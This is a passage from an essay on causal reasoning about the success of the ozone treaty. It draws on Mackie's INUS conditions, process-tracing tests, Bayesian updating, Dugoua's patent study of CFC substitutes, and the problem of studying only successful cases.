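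The remedy is a threshold that a person could apply without knowing whether governments signed. One possible threshold is that scientists from several countries have published a joint assessment. Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, describes how six separate reports on ozone were circulating in the early 1980s. The scientist Robert Watson thought that industry was exploiting the differences between them, and organised a joint report, which appeared in 1986. By this threshold, the factor was present in 1987, so the claim survives. The claim is much weaker than the claim that governments need proof, but a treaty signed without a joint assessment would refute it.

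The definition of the outcome can shift in the same way. Faced with the missing proof, a defender may decide that only the 1990 phase-out counts as the real success, not the 50 percent cut agreed in 1987. That choice is legitimate as long as the defender also stops using the 1987 signing as evidence for other factors.

### Causes that back each other up

People usually judge whether a factor was necessary in a particular case by asking whether the outcome would have occurred without it. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, which covers later work by the philosopher J. L. Mackie, calls a cause that meets this test "necessary in the circumstances".

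The test breaks down in cases of overdetermination, where an outcome has more causes than it needed. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) gives the example of a man shot through the heart by two bullets from a firing squad at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither was necessary by the test, yet he would have lived if neither had hit him.

Pre-emption is a related problem, in which one cause produces an effect that a back-up would otherwise have produced. In another of Mackie's examples, Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had not, the head of their gang would have sent other members to do it. Smith and Jones still committed the crime, even though it would have happened without them.

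The ozone treaty may have taken the place of a similar American law. DeSombre writes that strict domestic rules seemed inevitable to US companies. If Congress would otherwise have ended American CFC production by 1996, the date in the treaty, then the treaty would fail the "but for" test for American production and score zero on the Oslo-Potsdam formula, even though it set the limits that companies actually followed. That zero would correctly measure how much the treaty reduced American production, but it would be misleading as evidence of whether a treaty can end production, because the same treaty might do so in a country that would not have passed such a law.

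According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the threat of American law also helped to win DuPont's support for international limits, so anyone who imagines history without that threat has to remove its effect on DuPont too.

Overdetermination may have occurred in individual factories. From 1990 the United States taxed ozone-depleting substances, starting at $1.37 a pound for the main CFCs and reaching $5.35 by 1995. By the middle of the decade the tax had tripled the price of many of these substances. Either the tax or the coming ban might have been enough to make a manufacturer switch, in which case neither was necessary. DeSombre reports that some people credit the tax more than the regulations, but argues that the tax would have been unlikely without the treaty. If so, removing the treaty would remove both causes, which makes the treaty necessary for the switch even though neither the tax nor the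 ban was.

Philosophers still disagree about such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, David Lewis, the best-known defender of a "but for" theory, radically revised it because of doubts about pre-emption. Hitchcock (2007) judged none of the many proposed solutions entirely satisfactory. Andreas and Guenther (2022) instead test whether the effect follows from the cause once we set aside the information about whether the effect occurred. On this test, each bullet counts as a cause of death. Two people can therefore agree about everything that happened to the ozone treaty, and about what would have happened without it, and still disagree about what caused the phase-out.

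### A needed part of a set

Mackie's own solution builds on the idea of a sufficient set, like the match, dry wood and air that together make a fire. In Mackie's example, experts blame a house fire on a short circuit. The short circuit started the fire only because flammable material was nearby and there was no sprinkler in the right place. An overturned oil stove could have started a fire instead.

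Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, the outcome occurs exactly when

(A and X) or Y

where A is the cause, X is whatever A needs alongside it, and Y covers every other route to the outcome. Neither A nor X is sufficient alone. For an ozone example, A could be trade measures, X could be payments to poorer countries, and Y could be a powerful state that forces everyone to join.

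Mackie points out that people can know A was a cause without being able to list everything in X and Y. That makes causal claims easier to support, but someone who wants to copy the treaty needs to know what is in X.

Mackie also noticed that what counts as the cause depends on the comparison. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" can mean "Why did he develop it now and not earlier?", and the answer may be a dose of radiation. It can also mean "Why did he develop it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not?", and then radiation cannot be the answer.

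Writers who credit the ozone hole for the treaty and writers who credit the structure of the industry may be making different comparisons. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, cites Falkner's count of five companies in four countries that dominated CFC production. The small number of producers can hardly explain why governments could agree only on research and vague promises in 1985 but accepted binding cuts in 1987, because there were few producers in both years. It may still help to explain why governments cut CFCs faster than carbon dioxide.

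### How many rules fit one success

One success settles little about which conditions are necessary or sufficient. Drollette (2023), in *Interview with Susan Solomon*, reports Solomon's view that environmental successes have three things in common: the problem felt personal, people could readily perceive it, and practical solutions existed. Each factor is either present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. A complete rule specifies whether the treaty succeeds or fails under each combination. Here are three such rules.

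| Personal | Perceptible | Practical | Rule: success takes all three | Rule: any one is enough | Rule: only practical solutions matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | success | success | success |
| yes | yes | no | failure | success | failure |
| yes | no | yes | failure | success | success |
| yes | no | no | failure | success | failure |
| no | yes | yes | failure | success | success |
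| no | yes | no | failure | success | failure |
| no | no | yes | failure | success | success |
| no | no | no | failure | failure | failure |

If Solomon is right that all three factors were present, the ozone treaty belongs in the top row, where the three rules agree. The treaty provides no evidence about the other seven rows, where the rules might differ. Other successes with all three factors would also fall in the top row.

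Each of the eight rows has two possible results, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The ozone treaty's success settles the result in the top row, which leaves 128 rules.

Many of those 128 rules are absurd. Under some of them, a treaty fails because practical solutions exist. Suppose instead that adding a factor never turns a success into a failure. Only 20 of the 256 rules meet this requirement. A success with all three factors rules out just one of the 20, the rule that treaties always fail, leaving 19.

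Six factors give 64 combinations and more than 18 quintillion possible rules for which combinations succeed. If no factor ever hurts, 7,828,354 rules are possible (a Dedekind number), and a success with all six factors present rules out only one of them. The Dedekind number for nine factors, as many as recur in writing about the ozone treaty, has 42 digits and was unknown until Jäkel (2023), in *A computation of the ninth Dedekind Number*, and others calculated it.

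A success that lacks one of the six factors eliminates 7,581 rules, compared with one for a success that has all six. These are the 7,580 rules that make the missing factor necessary, plus the rule that treaties always fail. They are still only about a tenth of one percent of the total.

*Inus Conditions and Justification* gives a similar example, in which a pupil shows mastery by answering at least five of six questions correctly. No single question is necessary, since a pupil can miss any one and still pass. If a pupil gets exactly five right, each of those answers was needed, but if the pupil gets all six right, none was, because the other five would have been enough. Someone who sees only the perfect paper and the word "pass" cannot tell whether the pass mark was one, five or six. Writers who infer from the ozone treaty's success that every favourable factor was needed are likewise guessing,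 because the treaty might have succeeded with fewer.

These counts are not probabilities, because some rules are much more plausible than others. We can eliminate many of them using what we know about chemistry, trade and politics, but that knowledge comes from outside the record of which factors were present and whether the treaty succeeded.

The assumption that no factor ever hurts is also doubtful. DeSombre traces the smuggling of CFCs in the 1990s partly to two measures that helped the phase-out. The extra time for developing countries kept a legal supply available, and the American tax made illegal CFCs attractive to buyers. Industry estimates suggested that up to 20 percent of CFCs then in use might have come from the black market. DeSombre thinks the benefits were much greater than this damage, which is plausible, but a measure can still help and hurt at once. If some factors can hurt,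 even more rules are consistent with the one success.

### Profit, science and rival networks

Either of two simple explanations of the treaty would leave only one possible rule. The economic explanation is that a chemical company wanted the high profits of a market with few sellers. The scientific one is that experts reached a consensus and governments followed it. Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, finds both inadequate. He argues that two rival policy networks fought over regulation for years, and that one came to dominate mainly by winning over allies from the other. Those defections contributed to the losing network's collapse.

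The difference between American and European companies shows that the prospect of long-term profit was not sufficient to make a company support cuts. Maxwell and Briscoe explain that CFCs had become a poor business for DuPont because demand had fallen after the aerosol ban, factories had spare capacity, and prices after inflation had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont could expect better margins on substitutes. But Maxwell and Briscoe also write that European producers had the same long-term economic interests, and those producers initially accepted limits only if output could keep growing.

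Science alone was not enough either. European governments had access to the same joint assessment as the American government, and the European Community still resisted. In Grundmann's 2002 account, governments used the joint reports to justify controls on CFCs, but rising public concern was a much more important driving force. Scientists who campaigned for controls helped create that concern. American environmental groups lobbied so effectively in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked the US State Department to restrain them.

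Some of Grundmann's evidence for public concern is thin. He found eight articles in the *New York Times* in the weeks before the signing and only two reports in the German press. The coverage may also have been partly a result of American policy. Winfried Lang, an Austrian diplomat at the talks, recalled that the US delegation courted the media to put pressure on reluctant governments. Lang left open whether the pressure worked or the Europeans changed their minds for reasons of their own.

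These arguments show that neither profit nor scientific agreement was sufficient alone, but both may still have been necessary. Few serious scholars claim that either was sufficient. Maxwell and Briscoe, who emphasise DuPont's interests, also credit the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. Grundmann's alternative depends on these causes too. If one network won by recruiting from the other, DuPont was its most valuable recruit, and explaining why DuPont changed sides involves profit, science and American law. Grundmann's account is best read as a description of how those causes combined.

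### Design and luck

DeSombre's explanation has two parts. Negotiators designed the treaty well, and they were working on an unusually favourable problem.

DeSombre's evidence of good design includes the people who ran the treaty between meetings, as well as the payments and the voting procedure. At its third meeting, the committee in charge of the Multilateral Fund rejected every work programme the implementing agencies had submitted, because the programmes were confusing and overlapped. The rejection shocked the agencies, which then coordinated their work better. Oil and gas companies sent representatives to the treaty's technical panels on halons, and these representatives then changed how their companies fought fires.

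The negotiators were lucky in the kind of problem they faced. The ozone-depleting chemicals were man-made and had limited uses, the scientific uncertainty was easier to resolve than in comparable problems, and the rich countries that worried most about ozone loss had also caused most of it. Some of the main producers of these chemicals were also the main inventors of the substitutes, which DeSombre attributes partly to "happy coincidence".

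In Mackie's formula, design is A and luck is X. The ozone treaty had both good design and good luck, so we cannot tell from its success whether either would have been enough without the other. To find out whether good design works without luck, we would need a treaty with a similar design and a harder problem. It is just as reasonable to doubt that good design was needed, since the problem may have been so favourable that a clumsy treaty would have succeeded too.

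DeSombre answers part of this doubt by arguing that the change in industry "would have been inconceivable without international regulation". Yet the same article makes strict American rules seem inevitable. Both can be true only if the American market was too small to recover the cost of developing substitutes, and DeSombre suggests that it might have been. The size of that market makes this uncertain. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, so American producers together had at most almost half of world capacity. Even a somewhat smaller guaranteed market might have justified a good deal of research, in which case domestic law alone could have brought about much of the innovation that DeSombre credits to the treaty.

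### When "many factors interacted" is an explanation

A writer who accepts all this may conclude that many factors interacted, as Epstein and colleagues did about their 26 variables. They say only that interactions "may have" produced the treaty's success, and they acknowledge the limits of a single case. If each variable were either present or absent, there would be about 67 million possible combinations, and the treaty shows the outcome of one.

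Naming several causes is not in itself evasive, because a single-cause explanation is wrong if the outcome depended on a combination. A single-cause headline can also hide an interaction between causes. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, for example, describes a "virtuous circle" in which technical advances made policy easier.

Saying that "many factors interacted" explains the treaty's success only if we specify which combinations would have failed. DeSombre's account of the trade measures does this. The ban on trade with non-members threatened countries that imported CFCs, but it was a weak threat to China and India, which could make their own. If they stayed out, they could also supply other non-members, and the ban would lose its force against importers too. Trade measures without payments should therefore have failed to secure universal membership.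 China joined as soon as governments had set the terms of the fund, and India followed in 1992. This sequence fits the claim but doesn't prove it. A treaty that brought in such producers with trade measures alone would be evidence against it.

Other entries on a long list are less informative. Epstein and colleagues note that ozone-depleting substances are invisible and drift across borders, which usually makes cooperation harder. They suggest that in this case these features "seem to have motivated participants" because there was also a sense of looming crisis. That could be right, but if writers count drifting pollution as an obstacle whenever talks fail and as a motive whenever they succeed, it will fit every result. To explain anything, they would have to say in advance how much alarm turns the obstacle into a motive.

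## Testing explanations against the order of events

The ozone treaty gives researchers only one outcome to study, but thousands of dated records survive from the years around it, such as patents, votes and company announcements. Researchers can test explanations of the treaty against these records. If governments signed because substitutes were available, for example, the substitutes must have existed before September 1987, and there should be signs that companies or ministers knew about them.

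Political scientists call this method process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of "diagnostic evidence", meaning evidence that helps to tell whether a claim is true.

### Four kinds of test

Collier describes four tests, which originated with the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, and illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze". In the story, a racehorse has disappeared and its trainer, John Straker, has died from a blow to the head.

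- A straw in the wind makes a claim slightly more or less plausible. The stable dog did not bark on the night the horse disappeared, so perhaps it knew the visitor.
- A hoop test eliminates a claim that fails it, but passing proves little. Someone hid opium in the stable boy's curry, which only a member of Straker's household could have done. The suspect Fitzroy Simpson did not belong to the household, so Holmes rules him out.
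- A smoking gun strongly confirms a claim, but its absence proves little. The drugged curry is a smoking gun for the claim that the plot began in Straker's household.
- A doubly decisive test confirms one claim and eliminates its rivals. A single clue rarely does this. Holmes combines several and concludes that the horse kicked Straker.

The kind of test a piece of evidence provides also depends on what the investigator assumes. Simpson's timid appearance clears him if timid people never commit savage murders, but if they only rarely do, it is a straw in the wind, which makes his guilt less likely without ruling it out.

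"Never" and "rarely" express different probabilities. Humphreys and Jacobs, in the *Bayesian Answers* chapter of *Integrated Inferences*, describe each test by the chance of finding the clue if the claim is true and the chance of finding it if the claim is false. The numbers below are illustrative, and those in the last two columns are for an investigator who began with 50 percent confidence in the claim.

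| Test | Chance of the clue if the claim is true | Chance of the clue if the claim is false | Confidence if the clue turns up | Confidence if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 99% | 50% | 66% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | 40% | 1% | 98% | 38% |
| Doubly decisive | 99% | 1% | 99% | 1% |

None of the results reaches 0 or 100 percent. Andrew Bennett points out in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* that under this approach nobody should ever be completely certain of an explanation, so it is too absolute to call passing a test "necessary" or "sufficient" for accepting one.

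The result also depends on the starting confidence. *Integrated Inferences* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a hundred and a test that is right 99 percent of the time. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive, but so do 99 of the 9,900 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only a 50 percent chance of having the disease, even though the test is as strong as the one in the bottom row of the table.

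### Were substitutes ready first?

Some writers hold that replacements for CFCs already existed when governments signed the treaty. Dugoua quotes a 2002 *New York Times* article that credits the treaty's success largely to substitutes that were "readily available". Pielke holds that "innovation preceded a treaty". Strictly stated, the claim is that companies had finished substitutes for the main uses of CFCs before September 1987. The date is therefore a hoop test for the claim. DuPont is the natural company to examine because it was the largest CFC producer.

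Pielke reports in a Dialogue Earth essay that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a CFC replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. DeSombre writes that DuPont stopped looking for new CFC substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s, having already found other propellants for spray cans. The company resumed the search in 1986, after the Vienna Convention and during negotiations on the Protocol.

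In 1980 DuPont knew of a promising molecule and a way to make it, but it had no substitute ready to sell, because nobody had established that the molecule was safe, would work in existing equipment or could be produced cheaply in bulk. Dugoua explains that manufacturers ended their research around 1981 because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation.

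Pielke also counts more than 20 patent applications that DuPont filed immediately before and after the signing. Only those filed before the signing can support the claim that innovation came first. Even these are weak evidence if DuPont made the inventions after 1986, when it already expected limits on CFCs.

In 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an American industry group, said that fully satisfactory alternatives would not become available "in the foreseeable future". The industry opposed regulation and had reason to say this whether or not it was true, so the statement is very weak evidence. DeSombre considers and rejects the possibility that companies played down their progress while continuing to work in secret, citing a memoir by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and a paper by Alan Miller. Patent applications are a useful check on these accounts because companies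 file them to protect inventions and have no reason to tailor them to a later history of the treaty.

### Fourteen molecules and a comparison group

Dugoua used patents and scientific articles for the first statistical study of whether the treaty led to research on substitutes. Chemists already knew that a good substitute needed a structure close to that of a CFC, so that it would behave similarly in a refrigerator, but with less chlorine. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Dugoua compiled a list of 14 such molecules, twelve of them from a December 1988 report on the health and environmental effects of possible substitutes.

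Dugoua then searched about 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million articles for the molecules' names. Chemicals often have many names (HCFC-22 has 39 others), so a program collected the alternatives first. The search found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. Dugoua dated each patent by its application date, which is closer to the invention than the grant date is.

After 1987, patents naming the average substitute were 551 percent more frequent than before, and articles naming it were 594 percent more frequent. But chemical research might have grown in those years for reasons unrelated to ozone, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which industry uses in similar ways but the ozone treaty does not cover. From this group, Dugoua chose the 28 chemicals whose trends before 1987 were closest to those of the substitutes.

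The main method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group of interest. Suppose yearly patents per substitute rise from 5 to 30 while patents per pollutant rise from 5 to 9. The estimated effect is 25 minus 4, or 21 patents a year. In the actual data, Dugoua found about 21 extra patents a year for each substitute between 1988 and 1992, compared with an earlier average of 5.4. Dugoua also found about 13 extra articles a year for each substitute between 1988 and 1995, compared with an earlier average of 2.2.

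This method counts some documents more than once because about 40 percent of the patents name more than one substitute. Dugoua therefore tried a second method, synthetic control, which treats the 14 molecules as a single subject and counts each document once. It compares them with a mixture of pollutants, weighted to match the substitutes' record up to 1985 as closely as possible.

| Method | Increase in patents | Increase in articles | First year with a statistically significant effect |
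|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | about 400% | more than 500% | 1989 for patents, 1990 for articles |
| Synthetic control | about 135% | about 180% | 1989 for patents, 1992 for articles |

The lower figures are safer to quote because they avoid the double counting, and they still show that research on substitutes more than doubled. These numbers come from Dugoua's 2023 working paper. The version published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025 states the same conclusions in its abstract.

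Dugoua explains that the study's estimate combines the effect of the signing with the effects of ratification, the London and Copenhagen decisions, and the national laws that put all of these into practice. The 1989 rise in patents came before the London meeting, so the meeting can explain it only if companies already expected the phase-out.

The effect of scientific news is harder to separate from that of the treaty. In March 1988, six months after the signing, the Ozone Trends Panel blamed man-made chlorine for the ozone hole. A rise in patents from 1989 could be a response to either event. The comparison with benzene cannot show which, because neither event concerned benzene.

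Dugoua tests one way the news might have mattered, through pressure from consumers. American companies had to ask the EPA to approve each use of each substitute, and Dugoua sorted 1,001 of these requests by whether consumers would encounter the product. Six of the molecules were used only where consumers never see them, such as in industrial chillers and precision cleaning. Patents on almost all of these six also rose sharply after 1987. Consumer pressure is therefore unlikely to have been the main cause, although the news may still have led companies to expect stricter laws.

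### Hidden inventions and a worked update

If substitutes were ready before the treaty, companies may have kept them secret until it made them valuable. Dugoua argues that this would have produced a burst of patent applications within months of the signing. Several companies were working on the same molecules, so once a market was certain, each had reason to file before its competitors.

The monthly figures show no such spike, only a gradual rise. Also, of the 566 companies that patented substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had not done so before, and these newcomers filed 43 percent of the patents.

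Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much the missing spike should change someone's mind. The version in *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis* uses odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A reader initially gives a 50 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 1, to the claim that companies had hidden finished substitutes. If the claim is true, the chance of seeing no spike in patent filings is perhaps 20 percent, because companies might have filed their secret inventions slowly. If it is false, that chance is perhaps 90 percent. Seeing no spike therefore changes the odds to 1 × (0.20 / 0.90), or about 0.22 to 1, which is a probability of about 18 percent.

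To do the same calculation with whole numbers, imagine 100 possible histories, and suppose companies had hidden inventions in 50 of them. Ten of those 50 show no spike, and neither do 45 of the other 50. So 55 histories match the record, and companies had hidden inventions in 10 of them.

One piece of evidence supports the idea that companies had hidden substitutes. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and another large producer, Allied, applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily. Dugoua takes this as a sign that the two companies had a head start on some technologies. Suppose that such filings had an 80 percent chance of appearing if companies had hidden substitutes and a 40 percent chance if they had not. The filings would then double the odds of hidden substitutes, raising the probability from 18 to 31 percent. The absence of a spike also comes from patent records, so the two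 pieces of evidence may not be independent. Both the 80 and the 40 percent therefore have to be estimated given that there was no spike.

A reader who began at 80 percent would fall to 47 percent after learning about the missing spike, then rise to 64 percent after learning about the early filings. The two readers would still disagree. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, by Fairfield and Charman (2017), warns that nobody can set such probabilities unambiguously in qualitative research. Writing them down at least shows whether two people disagree about their starting points or about how a chemical company with a secret would behave.

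Judging by the patents, DuPont and Allied probably had a few valuable ideas by September 1987, but most of the work came later. Even their most cited patents date mainly from 1989 to 1991.

### What companies expected in 1987

Dugoua's study is strong evidence against the claim that companies already had finished substitutes, but it does not refute the weaker claim that they expected to be able to develop them. Chemists had known about these types of molecule for decades, and a 1934 patent covered the use of one of them in refrigeration. HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production, although its toxicity limited its uses.

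Companies could make some cuts without new chemicals, by using CFCs more carefully or by recovering and recycling them. In 1988 the US Food and Drug Administration approved HCFC-22 for fast-food foam packaging. These easy steps help explain why AT&T and DuPont could announce competitively priced alternatives for electronics and food packaging that same year, as DeSombre reports. The first cuts were cheap, but later ones, especially in refrigeration and air conditioning, were expensive and uncertain.

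Dugoua concludes that the 1987 targets reflected what industry thought it could achieve with enough research, and that the treaty then led companies to do that research, which lowered the expected cost of further cuts and made the stricter limits of 1990 and 1992 possible. The dates fit this account, since patents rose after Montreal and before London, but they also fit an account in which the scientific findings of 1988 drove both the research and the stricter limits.

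Pielke's essay quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who compared substitutes and regulation to a chicken and an egg. Substitutes required regulation, and in many people's minds regulation required "the promise of substitutes". Patent counts cannot show whether negotiators believed that promise. The governments' briefing papers from 1987 would be better evidence.

### Did scientific proof come first?

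An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, and one such test is whether the proposed cause came before its effect. Governments signed the ozone treaty before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic hole, so scientific proof fails this test as a cause of the signing. It passes as a cause of the 1990 agreement on a phase-out, but so do the growth in research on substitutes and the experience of negotiating the first treaty, so passing is only weak evidence that proof led to the phase-out.

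A more modest claim is that governments acted as scientists became more confident. The earlier record partly supports this. Congress held hearings in the same year as Molina and Rowland's paper, and the American aerosol ban followed. According to Pielke's essay, the science then became less certain as researchers discovered how complicated the problem was. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences suggested that the threat might be smaller than scientists had thought, and some members of Congress used its report to argue against regulation.

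Pielke takes this history to show that uncertainty need not prevent action. But regulation of the remaining uses of CFCs stalled in the same years, as one would expect if uncertainty did matter. The 1982 report may have prolonged this delay, but it came too late to have started it. The EPA had proposed a freeze on other uses in 1980, but industry blocked it, and a strongly anti-regulatory American administration took office in 1981. Companies also stopped their research at about that time.

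### Did the ozone hole force the agreement?

The first report of the hole, in May 1985, came too late to explain the Vienna Convention. The hole could still have helped bring about the Montreal Protocol, because governments knew about it for more than two years before they signed.

The claim that the hole "forced" agreement implies that it was sufficient, at least in the circumstances of the time. Benedick's memoir is evidence against this. In Dugoua's summary, Benedick describes a negotiation that was in doubt until the last minute, when unexpected events rescued it. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, overruled his own administration and approved the agreement. Some people think his cancer influenced him. In Europe, the United Kingdom, the most prominent opponent of regulation, finished its turn in the presidency of the European Community, leaving Germany, Denmark and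 Belgium to lead the European side. If the talks could still have failed in 1987, the discovery of the hole in 1985 had not made agreement certain.

The ozone hole is not among these turning points, but its absence is only weak, "straw in the wind" evidence that it didn't matter. News of the hole could have increased the pressure on every government without appearing as a separate event in the final weeks. It may also have affected how seriously Reagan took the risk of skin cancer.

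As a chief negotiator, Benedick also has reason to remember the outcome as uncertain, because uncertainty makes skilful negotiation more important. Dugoua notes that he relied only on articles in the *New York Times* and *Chemical and Engineering News* for his claim that the treaty was changing the direction of industry. The patent data support that claim. A comparable check on how close the negotiations were would be the confidential reports that other delegations sent home at the time.

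DeSombre takes the dates of DuPont's research from Benedick's memoir, so citing both adds no more evidence for those dates than citing Benedick alone.

The evidence on public opinion is less conclusive than it looks. Pielke's essay cites an American poll from December 1987 and January 1988 in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth of 28 environmental problems, with fewer than half of respondents seriously concerned. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the government signed because voters were panicking. But an issue ranked fourteenth can still worry enough people to influence policy, particularly if few voters oppose action. The essay also reports that newspapers in the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union carried very few stories on ozone between 1977 and 1985. Those figures end the year scientists reported the ozone hole, so they cannot show whether the discovery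 changed the coverage.

### Causes that rose and fell together

Some of the best evidence about timing comes from when companies started and stopped looking for substitutes. Manufacturers began research in the late 1970s, when the United States was restricting aerosols, and stopped around 1981, when further rules seemed unlikely. DuPont resumed in 1986, when governments were negotiating limits. Expected regulation explains all three changes, whereas a steady commercial interest in new products would have given companies no reason to stop.

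However, scientific concern followed a similar course: it was high after 1974, weaker in the early 1980s and stronger after 1985. If two explanations predict the same dates equally well, the fraction in Bayes' rule is 1 and the dates don't change the odds between them. The dates can rule out finished substitutes and final proof as causes of the 1987 signing, but they therefore cannot rank expected regulation, scientific concern and the ozone hole. Records of why DuPont's managers restarted the research could help rank them, if they were written in 1986 and not after the treaty became famous.

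These explanations may also be compatible. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier recommends work by Sherry Zaks, who argues that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. Scientific concern could have influenced DuPont by making regulation more likely. In that case, evidence for one explanation would also support the other, and it would make little sense to ask which was the real cause.

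DuPont resumed its research in 1986, before the treaty that supposedly encouraged it. The signing could not have caused this, but the expectation of a treaty could have, just as it may have led producers to raise their output before 1987. Dugoua finds that the number of patents stayed flat until 1987 and suggests that companies may hardly have anticipated the agreement. The flat numbers are weak evidence of that, because research takes time to produce inventions. Some patents filed in 1989 may have come from work that began in 1986.

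Allowing for anticipation makes it easy to defend almost any claim, because anything that happened before the treaty can be described as an effect of expecting it. The explanation therefore needs evidence that people expected the treaty at the time. There is good evidence of this for DuPont's decision in 1986, since governments had adopted the Vienna Convention and were openly negotiating limits. But DuPont identified HFC-134a in 1976, nine years before that convention. An expected ozone treaty is a poor explanation for that. Expected American rules are a much better one, because a White House task force under President Ford had recommended that federal agencies begin work on restricting CFCs.

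## What goes wrong when only successes are studied

Patents, votes and company announcements can show that a factor played a part in the ozone treaty. But someone who studies only that treaty, or only a few celebrated successes, can't tell whether the same factor was just as common in treaties that failed. Social scientists call this selecting on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they succeeded (or failed) and drawing causal conclusions from those cases alone.

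### A useless factor that looks essential

In a hypothetical set of 100 environmental treaties, 20 succeeded. Scientists wrote a joint assessment before the talks in 80 percent of the successes and 80 percent of the failures.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a joint assessment | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| Without one | 4 | 16 | 20% |

Treaties succeeded equally often with and without an assessment. But a reader who sees only the 20 successes will find that four out of five had one, and may conclude that a treaty needs an assessment to succeed. Small samples make this problem worse, because a researcher who picks three of the successes at random has a 49 percent chance of finding that all three had an assessment.

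The successes alone do not even show whether the factor is associated with success or with failure. The next table keeps the same 20 successes and changes only the failures.

| Failures that had an assessment | Success rate with an assessment | Success rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of 80 | 33% | 8% |
| 64 of 80 | 20% | 20% |
| 76 of 80 | 17% | 50% |

An assessment looks very useful in the top row and harmful in the bottom row, and nobody can tell which row is true without looking at the failures.

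### Weak unions and fast growth

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Geddes found this mistake in research on economic growth. Scholars wanted to know why Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had grown so fast. In all five, governments had kept tight control over workers during the years of fastest growth, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy to grow. This seemed plausible because a quiet workforce might, for example, attract foreign investors or keep wages low enough for exporters to compete.

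Geddes checked whether slow-growing countries repressed labour less. The wider sample covered developing countries with World Bank data, except Communist countries, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those with long civil wars. Geddes scored each country from 1 (free unions and frequent legal strikes) to 4 (banned or state-run unions, no strikes, or severe violence against workers), and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. The table gives R², the share of the differences in growth that differences in repression account for. The bottom figure is from Geddes's working paper (1990).

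| Countries compared | R² |
|---|---|
| Seven in East Asia | 0.56 |
| Developing countries in general | 0.07 |
| Developing countries at least as advanced as South Korea | 0.01 |

Slow-growing countries turned out to repress labour as often as fast-growing ones. Choosing East Asia amounted to choosing success, even though the specialists who studied the region had not picked its countries for their growth. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year, compared with 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa. The result from East Asia alone looks like good support for the original claim. Geddes adds that simply comparing slow-growing and fast-growing countries cannot disprove the claim, because other causes of growth might be hiding a real effect.

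In *Insights and Pitfalls*, Collier and Mahoney (1996) doubt the re-test, in which Chile and Argentina are coded as having harsh repression and low growth. They argue that powerful labour movements in both countries helped cause economic crises, and that the repression came afterwards. On that reading, low growth followed a failure to control labour, which fits the original claim. They think recoding these two countries and Uruguay, and adding three East Asian countries that seem to be missing from the comparison of more advanced countries, would produce a substantial positive correlation.

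Whether repression helped growth therefore remains open. Scholars disagree about how to interpret Chile and Argentina, and they could not have had this disagreement while they were studying only the five successes.

### Two different errors

Collier and Mahoney also object that critics have treated two different problems as one. Statisticians have long warned that selecting cases by their outcome creates a bias, which usually makes a real cause look too weak. In the imaginary treaties, the problem was that a useless factor looked too strong.

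A real cause can look weak when only successes are studied. Suppose that each treaty gets a whole-number score from 0 to 10 for design and another for luck, that all combinations are equally common, and that a treaty's success is the sum of its two scores. Across all treaties, raising the design score from 5 to 10 adds 5 points of success. If only treaties with at least 15 points are studied, those with a design score of 5 all have exactly 15, because they need a luck score of 10 to qualify. Those with a design score of 10 qualify with a luck score of 5 or more, and average 17.5. The same improvement in design then seems to add only 2.5 points. In Collier and Mahoney's illustration, the estimated effect of a cause falls from 0.77 to 0.18 when only the high-scoring cases remain.

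By this logic, the link between repression and growth should have been weaker among the fast-growing economies of East Asia than in the wider sample, but Geddes found that it was stronger. Collier and Mahoney take this as a sign that something else affected the result, perhaps that growth had different causes in different places.

They think researchers who write case studies face a further risk. These researchers are good at finding explanations nobody had thought of, but in an extreme case they will find unusual ones, and they may wrongly assume that these also matter in ordinary cases. Tracing events more closely does not remove this risk, because the ozone treaty remains exceptional however much historians learn about it.

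Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba, whom Collier and Mahoney quote, overstated the problem when they wrote that "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about causes from cases that all have the same outcome. Collier and Mahoney answer that such cases can still rule out factors that some of them lack, suggest new explanations and support counterfactuals. Geddes accepts that studies of successes are ideal for developing ideas, but denies that they can test those ideas.

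### Cases that disappeared

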